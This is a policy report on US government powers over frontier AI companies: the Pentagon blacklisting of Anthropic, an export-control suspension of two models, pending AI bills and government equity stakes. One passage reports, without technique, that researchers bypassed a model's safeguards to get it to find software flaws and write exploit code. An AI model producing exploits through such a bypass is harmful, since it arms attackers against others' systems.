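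In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She concluded that its public criticism of the government was a "substantial motivating factor" in the decision to blacklist it. An internal Pentagon memorandum had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She wrote that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have cleared up if asked. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* quotes her as saying that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

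The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to not perform national security work that the department considered authorized and necessary. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

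The two decisions can both stand because they concern different statutes, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. They are harder to reconcile on the facts, since Lin thought a hearing would have exposed a basic error, while the Washington majority treated the lack of one as harmless because it wouldn't have changed the decision.

Henderson seems to have the better reading of the statute. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean little more than arrange, operate or control. But the phrase ends a list that starts with sabotage, and a supplier that states its restrictions in the contract isn't sabotaging anything. On the majority's reading, almost any software company that limits how customers use its product could be a supply chain risk. The majority's worry is still real, because a buyer can't easily inspect a model's weights to find out what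 it will refuse to do in an emergency.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, and a Trump-aligned think tank opposed it. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, so three examples are weak support for the prediction. As of November 20, the request was still pending and the two sides hadn't settled.

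### How a blacklist puts pressure on a company

A supply chain designation takes no property, so the government pays no compensation. The company keeps its model, its staff and its other customers, but the designation can still cost it a lot of money.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with its other sales. It stood to lose more business from other companies. A contractor has to keep Claude out of its work for the Pentagon, and a large contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to check which team uses it for which project. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation.

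Hegseth's announcement in February threatened much worse harm, because Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power Anthropic depends on and also work for the military. If they had been forced to choose between the two, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models. Neither statute gives the defense secretary that much power, since both concern what goes into the government's own purchases. The ban that the Washington court upheld covers only the use of Claude in Defense Department work, and civilian agencies may still buy it under that ruling.

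The First Amendment gives a blacklisted company some protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could be liable for violating a trash hauler's free-speech rights if it ended his contract because he had criticized the county. A government may drop a supplier because its product is unsuitable, but it generally can't do so to punish criticism. That is why the two sides fought so hard over the Pentagon's motive.

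Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling put other American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The concern is reasonable even if Hegseth's fears about Claude were sincere, because a competitor can now see what may happen to a company that refuses.

Anthropic could afford to refuse, and its revenue kept growing fast during the dispute. But Lin's injunction had been in force since March, so the growth doesn't prove that Anthropic could have survived the ban Hegseth announced.

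### Which rights would the state have gained?

The table applies the five ownership rights to what the Pentagon threatened, might have demanded or did. Each row assumes that the measure was lawful and that Anthropic obeyed.

| Measure | Decide what is made | Appoint managers | Choose customers | Keep the profit | Sell or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order for Claude | Owners | Owners | Owners, but they must serve the state first | Owners | Owners |
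| Claude without the two limits | Owners | Owners | Owners, but they must serve the state on its terms | Owners | Owners |
| Forced retraining | State, for the version it orders | Owners | Owners, but they must serve the state on its terms | Owners | Owners |
| Ban on Claude in Pentagon work | Owners | Owners | Owners, except for Pentagon work | Owners, on fewer sales | Owners |
| Ban on all business with military contractors | Owners, if they can still get computing power | Owners | Owners, except for any military contractor | Owners, on far fewer sales | Owners, but no military contractor could buy |

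None of these measures would have nationalized Anthropic, and its directors would still have decided whatever the orders didn't cover. The orders under the Defense Production Act would mainly have taken away Anthropic's right to turn down a customer. The bans would have left that right in place but penalized the company for using it against the Pentagon.

Forced retraining comes closest to government control without ownership. Anthropic replaces its models every few months, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the order for each new version, and someone would have to decide what each retrained model should still refuse. If Pentagon officials decided that, they would be making some of the most important choices about the company's main product, even though its shares, profits and management stayed in private hands.

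## Can the US government stop an AI company from training or releasing a model?

The US government can stop an AI company from releasing a model, at least for a few weeks. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter relying on export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. That night Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer. The letter concerned a different matter from the Pentagon's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act against the company, which the Pentagon never carried out. No federal law clearly lets officials forbid an American company to train a model, though bills in Congress would.

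### Chips, weights and foreign colleagues

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed slower chips that fell just below the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. These export controls restrict what Chinese companies can train, but not what American companies train at home.

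In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in its 2023 reporting order. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, though close allies got easier terms. Weights that anyone could download were exempt. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

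A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical data to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats it as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose. Chip companies and universities have been subject to the rule for decades, and they apply for licences for particular employees.

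The deemed export rule probably doesn't cover people who merely use a model. The rule concerns technology and source code, and someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer but no weights. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet isn't exporting anything. In 2024 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it. The bill died in the Senate. The government could answer that some of a model's output, such as working attack code, is itself controlled technology.

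### Letters to a single company

The Commerce Department's regulations let it tell a company by letter, without issuing a public rule, that a particular product, customer or destination requires a licence. The letter takes effect when it arrives and binds only the company that receives it, and the department doesn't have to publish it.

Nvidia received such a letter about its best AI chips in August 2022, some weeks before the public rule. It received another in April 2025 about the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the public rules, and warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. Such letters are useful in urgent cases, because a public rule takes months to write and gives buyers time to stock up. But a company can't plan for a limit it learns about only when the letter arrives, and its competitors may not face the same limit.

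### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

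The government was concerned that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that every company's safeguards can be bypassed. It said that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one. It added that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

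Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and cites them in its own defense, and the government has published no detailed account. The officials' first reaction is still understandable. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. A short pause to check the Amazon report would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days is harder to justify if Anthropic's tests were right.

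During those days Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On June 26 the department allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the group at more than a hundred companies plus some government agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

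Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but no law required that approval. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a process for companies to share new models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. Yet ten days after the order, Anthropic couldn't sell its model without the government's consent.

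When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to the government's testers, set aside computing power for government research, and report serious bypasses quickly. It presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. Outsiders can't tell whether officials demanded any of it in return for lifting the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

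### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order didn't restrict American customers, but they lost access anyway. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, and the order took effect immediately. The company could either cut off everyone or risk breaking the law every time a foreigner logged in. Willful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison.

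Business customers made sorting users even harder because many of them build Claude into their own software. A request may come from a sales tool or an automated program, with no sign of who typed the question. National Law Review warned these companies that they might be making deemed exports themselves if their foreign employees could reach the models indirectly.

With a month's notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check, and Americans could have kept using the model. Because the order barred foreigners and took effect immediately, it became a ban for everyone. Officials may or may not have foreseen this, but they will be able to foresee it if they issue a similar order.

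The clause on foreign employees could slow training because frontier AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, and those researchers can hardly improve a model they aren't allowed to use. An order like this could badly delay the next model if it stayed in force for a year, even though no law would forbid the company from training one.

### What reasons and review was Anthropic owed?

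The export statute gave Anthropic very little recourse. A general law requires most federal agencies to explain their decisions and lets courts overturn arbitrary ones, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from it. A company can apply for a licence and appeal to a senior official in the same department. A court may still hear a claim that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

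Anthropic's best constitutional precedent is a 2014 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that the government had denied due process to Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners. President Barack Obama had ordered Ralls in 2012 to sell four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that, even in a matter of national security, the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic says the department's letter contained no specifics and that officials described their evidence only orally. But courts let officials act first in an emergency and hear the other side soon afterward, so an emergency justification would have been fairly strong on June 12 and weaker each week after.

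Anthropic negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them. Anthropic would also have been unlikely to receive compensation, because the Supreme Court denied it to the owners of gold mines that the government closed in 1942.

The episode drew criticism from people who took no side on whether Fable was dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

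### Secrecy orders for private inventors

Since 1951, the Invention Secrecy Act has explicitly allowed the government to order private inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if no public money paid for them. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. An inventor who then discloses the invention can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. Each order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely, and roughly 6,000 have been in force in recent years.

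In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to patent an encryption device and received a secrecy order. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within weeks.

The Act is a poor tool for stopping an AI model, because it applies only to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, and frontier AI companies rely mostly on trade secrets. A secrecy order also restricts disclosure rather than training. Unlike export controls, the Act lets an inventor claim compensation for the damage an order causes.

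### An accord that nobody can enforce

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so no official can use it to delay a model. By itself, it ranks below even a reporting law on the scale from reporting to control.

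The six companies might still hesitate to break the Accord, because the government that signed it buys from several of them and controls exports for all of them. The government had also already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline falls in early 2027. The report can't stop a training run either, but it could recommend a law that would.

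### Obernolte's emergency orders

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, drafted a bill with what amounts to a kill switch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its requirements concern reporting and auditing. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The biggest developers, those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need regular assessments by a government-licensed private organization.

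Section 8 is where the bill goes beyond reporting. It lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, its release or even its use inside the company if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. An order would work like this:

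1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. He must first let the company respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
2. The company has to obey at once. It has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must hand over all the information he relied on, and he bears the burden of proof.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To continue the ban, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with new findings.
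4. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional objections to the law itself.

A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received reasons, evidence and a hearing date in June, but it wouldn't necessarily have got Fable back any sooner. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable ban, and no ordinary court challenge could shorten it. The company's main argument, that rival AI models could do the same thing, might also have been weaker. The bill excludes dangers from information that the public can already get, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Anthropic would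 have had a stronger argument that a few minor flaws came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Obernolte also tries to prevent a repeat of the June letter. His bill makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken for that reason under any other law would be unenforceable. This is the bill's most important protection for companies, but an official who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, could argue that section 8 doesn't apply.

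### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed a much more drastic law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on September 3 and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders also wants the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies.

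The bill's permanent ban concerns systems that most people think don't exist yet, but its rules for "advanced" AI would affect companies immediately. Companies would have to stop developing the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, a company would need a permit to develop or distribute such a model and a further approval before deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous model, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

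Obernolte's bill lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could use that power only to exempt companies from the rules. Sanders and Casar would give their new department much more discretion. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's secretary would decide which models count as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changes. This flexibility is sensible because any fixed computing threshold goes out of date, but it would also let a secretary bring a particular company under the permit system by setting the threshold to cover its models.

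Companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centers and computer systems. That goes well beyond hosting a resident inspector, though access alone wouldn't give the secretary authority over any of the companies' decisions.

Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a forced dissolution that cancels the company's charter. It would be unusual for the federal government to do this, because American companies normally get their charters from a state, most often Delaware.

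Forfeiture would let the government acquire a model without buying it. Courts don't generally treat the forfeiture of property used in a crime as a taking, so the owner gets no compensation, though the Constitution does forbid excessive fines. The sponsors seem to want dangerous models destroyed, not run by the state, and they announced that the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But a later administration might prefer to keep a forfeited model.

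The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley, would forbid a company to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in an Energy Department testing program. Officials could demand the model's code and weights for the tests. The bill would also require the department to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization.

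### When does a permit become an order?

A permit system only lets officials refuse, but they can use that power to choose a company's product without giving an order. A company that can't work without a permit has to find out what officials would approve. Suppose a company applies to train a better coding model. Officials refuse without giving reasons and mention that the Air Force needs a model for planning. The company changes its application and gets the permit.

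Something like this has already happened with chips. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. The export statute forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, but Nvidia had little reason to object, since the deal let it keep 85% of revenue it could not otherwise have earned.

Discretionary permits still leave a company some freedom that direct orders wouldn't. Officials have to wait for the company to propose something, and it can choose to stop training frontier models and sell its old ones. But a frontier AI company that did so would soon have little to sell, so the option to stop would be worth much less to Anthropic than to a maker of hair dryers.

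The table shows what each measure would let officials do, and what would happen to a new model if they did nothing.

| Measure | If officials do nothing | What they can order | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company trains and releases it | Nothing | Voluntary reporting |
| Hawley's testing bill | The company can train it, but can't release it outside the program | Delivery of code, weights and data | Compulsory reporting, backed by a ban |
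| Export-control letter | The company trains and releases it | An end to access by foreigners | A veto with few limits |
| FRONTIER Act | The company trains and releases it | A temporary halt to training, release or internal use | A veto with published limits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The company can do neither, if the model counts as advanced | Refusal of a permit, changes to a model, or its shutdown | Closest to control |

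What happens when officials fail to act may matter more than how many powers they have. If the department is slow, the public loses some protection under Obernolte's bill, while the industry stops under the Sanders and Casar bill. Such delays are common, as the overdue policies on biological research and DNA screening showed. Sanders and Casar would reply that stopping the industry is the safer mistake, and they are right if advanced AI is as dangerous as they think. Even then, a secretary who wanted to prolong the pause could do so by never finishing the rules.

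Published criteria do the most to prevent officials from using a permit requirement to give a company orders. American drug law lists the grounds on which regulators may refuse a new medicine, and a company that meets the requirements can expect approval whether or not officials like its plans. AI criteria would be harder to write because nobody can list the next model's dangers in advance, and a company may train its model to pass a published test. These difficulties are a good reason to make the criteria broad and revise them often, but not to go without them.

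Drug law also sets a 180-day deadline, though reviews often take longer, and it gives the company a hearing and then an appeal to a court. A deadline for AI permits would need a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Automatic approval might let a dangerous model through before officials had finished testing it. The deadline would achieve little if missing it meant automatic refusal, unless the company could then challenge that refusal in court.

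An appeal works best when someone outside the department decides it. The FRONTIER Act initially falls short of this, because the secretary who issues a provisional order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. A judge reviews the case only after a final order.

Permit laws also need to limit what officials can demand in exchange for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court held that this condition was unrelated to the harm the agency claimed to be preventing, so the state had to pay for the access it wanted. The ruling concerns land, and courts may not extend it to AI, but Congress could write the same principle into a permit law. Officials could then require a company to improve a model's filter before release, but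 they could not demand a share of its revenue or a model for the Air Force.

A strict permit system with limits like these would still be regulation, because a company that met the criteria could train whatever models it wanted. Without such limits, the Department of Artificial Intelligence could come to direct the main product of every frontier AI company, even though shareholders would still own the companies. The Sanders and Casar bill could lead to either outcome, because so much depends on rules that the new department would write.

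### The bills after the November elections

None of the bills had become law by the end of November 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won a majority in the November elections. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". He adds that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

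Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight and could veto a permit law. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Obernolte's bill has a better chance of winning that majority or Trump's signature, because Obernolte is a Republican and his bill leaves models legal until officials find a specific danger. The Commerce Department still has the powers it used on June 12 and could send a similar letter to any other frontier AI company.

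## Does a government shareholding give the state control?

A government can buy part of a company instead of giving it orders. Its influence then depends more on the terms of its shares than on their number, at least until it holds close to half the votes. The US government owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but can't appoint a director there. It owns a single share of US Steel, which lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

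### What comes with a share

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote, a claim on the profit and some information about the company. A contract can expand or remove any of these rights.

- **Votes.** Shareholders elect the board and approve big changes such as mergers. But a company can issue stock with no votes, or with ten votes a share, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a small fraction of its stock. An investor can also promise to vote as the board recommends.
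- **Board seats.** A shareholder normally gets these by winning elections. A contract can instead let an investor name a director, or send an observer who attends meetings without voting.
- **Profit.** Common stock earns whatever dividend the board declares. Preferred stock gets its dividend first, and a golden share may earn nothing at all.
- **Information.** Every shareholder in a listed company sees its published accounts. A large investor may negotiate for private figures, or agree to do without them.

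Governments also like warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. A warrant gains value if the stock rises, but it carries no votes until the holder uses it to buy shares.

Even a board seat gives a government only limited control. Under American company law, a director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a director the government nominates can't vote for something just because the Pentagon wants it.

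### Five American stakes

| Company | Size of stake | Votes and board | Money | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | Votes with the board on most matters; no seat | Same as other shareholders | Warrant for 5% more if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business |
| MP Materials, 2025 | About 15%, if the Pentagon converts its preferred stock and uses its warrant | Limited until it converts | Gains if the stock rises | Ten-year price guarantee and a loan |
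| US Steel, 2025 | One golden share | One director, and a veto over listed decisions | None | A national security agreement with the Japanese owner |
| AIG, 2008 | 79.9% | A majority of votes | 79.9% of any common dividend | An $85 billion loan |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Warrants for 79.9% of each | A federal agency took over the powers of both boards | From 2012, nearly all the profit for several years | Treasury money to keep both solvent |

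The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, using federal support it had already awarded to Intel but hadn't paid out. Intel's filing describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant, so the deal removed some conditions on Intel.

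The warrant is the only term that bears on a business decision. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of the business that makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel can still sell the factories, but its other shareholders' stakes would be diluted if the government bought those shares.

MP Materials mines and processes rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The Pentagon guaranteed it a minimum price for its main product for ten years and promised that buyers would take every magnet from a planned factory. James Litinsky, its chief executive, denied that this was nationalization and said the company still controlled itself. That is harder to argue for MP Materials than for Intel, because the UN Statistics Division lists a dominant government customer as a possible sign of government control. But the Pentagon can't easily pressure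 the company by threatening to stop buying, because it has promised to support it until the mid-2030s.

Nippon Steel had to accept the golden share to get approval to buy US Steel. The companies need the president's consent to cut the investment Nippon promised, move production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the chief executive that the administration would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan. The golden share pays no dividend, but it gave the government the power to keep a mill working, which its billions of dollars in Intel stock did not.

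### The rescues of 2008

In September 2008 the insurance company AIG couldn't pay what it owed on contracts that protected banks against losses on mortgage investments. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it up to $85 billion and demanded a 79.9% stake in return. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson picked a new chief executive within days. AIG didn't issue the stock until the following March, so the government's power in those first months came from the loan.

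Three trustees then held the stock and voted it for the Treasury's benefit. Owning four-fifths of the company didn't give officials complete control. That month, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to the division behind its losses because it had promised them in contracts signed before the rescue. The payments infuriated President Obama.

Starr International, run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, was the insurer's largest private shareholder before the rescue. Starr sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans didn't allow it to take a borrower's stock. But he awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, holding that any claim over the new stock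 belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no higher court has decided whether a government lender can demand ownership as a condition of a rescue.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American mortgages, came under government control that same month in a different way. Under a law Congress had passed in July, the Federal Housing Finance Agency became their conservator and took over the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. Private investors kept their shares throughout but had no say in either company. The Treasury received warrants for 79.9% of each company's common stock, but the government could direct the companies without exercising them. In 2012 the agency and the Treasury agreed that nearly all profit would go to the Treasury, and the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the law allowed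 this.

### Influence without shares

The way the government got its stake in Intel is more troubling than the little control the stake gives it. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers that came to light in a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the value of a friend in the administration, including for finding customers. The papers give only Intel's side, and Intel has kept the full meeting notes sealed. President Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before the deal, and the government hadn't yet paid Intel billions it had promised.

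A company that needs less from the government can refuse to give it control. In July 2026 Lutnick sought a 51% stake in Pure Lithium, a battery startup, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, which relies on Reuters reporting. The company offered 9.9%, but Commerce insisted on a majority, so Pure Lithium turned the deal down. Lutnick reportedly said the government needed control so that federal agencies could use the batteries. The free-market Cato Institute reasonably asks why the agencies couldn't buy them instead.

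Nvidia shows how much influence the government can have over a company in which it owns no shares. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on November 12, 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. The board rejected his first offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia said its directors had relied on assurances from senior officials that Huang posed no security risk (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

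That looks like state control over a manager's appointment, but the evidence is mixed. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day, so the directors had a good commercial reason to take Huang back. Still, Nvidia needs export licences from the same administration, so its board has to consider what the administration wants. By the start of December Trump was talking about a stake in Nvidia as well. His aides told Semafor to take the idea seriously, though nobody had raised it with the company.

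### Shares in the AI companies

The proposal for a government stake in AI companies came from inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it to Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. By early June officials were discussing having companies hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns possibly going to households. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Trump said on June 5 the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

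His advisers disagreed about where to put the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Neither plan would make a model safer or harder to steal.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other leading AI companies to contribute the same percentage to a common fund. Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes* adds that the plan would probably need approval from Congress. No terms were settled, so it isn't clear whether the shares would carry voting rights.

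Other companies were less interested. Anthropic held no talks about giving up stock, though Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) describes the company as open to similar ways of sharing AI's gains. Executives at Microsoft and Meta showed no interest, and one AI lobbyist told Semafor that even companies that praised the idea probably wouldn't follow through.

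*Time* magazine asked Trump in late September whether he would nationalize the frontier AI companies, and he said no. When asked about taking shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a deal.

At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $10. Altman's scheme would need to include several companies, and probably take much larger stakes, before households noticed the money.

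### Sanders's tax paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the government half the shares of companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, each company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The tax would also apply to later share issues, so the government's stake would stay at half.

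Sanders puts the fund at about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American. The payment would be annual, despite the magazine's headline. But share prices would surely fall once the state was about to take half of every company, so the fund would be worth less than $7 trillion.

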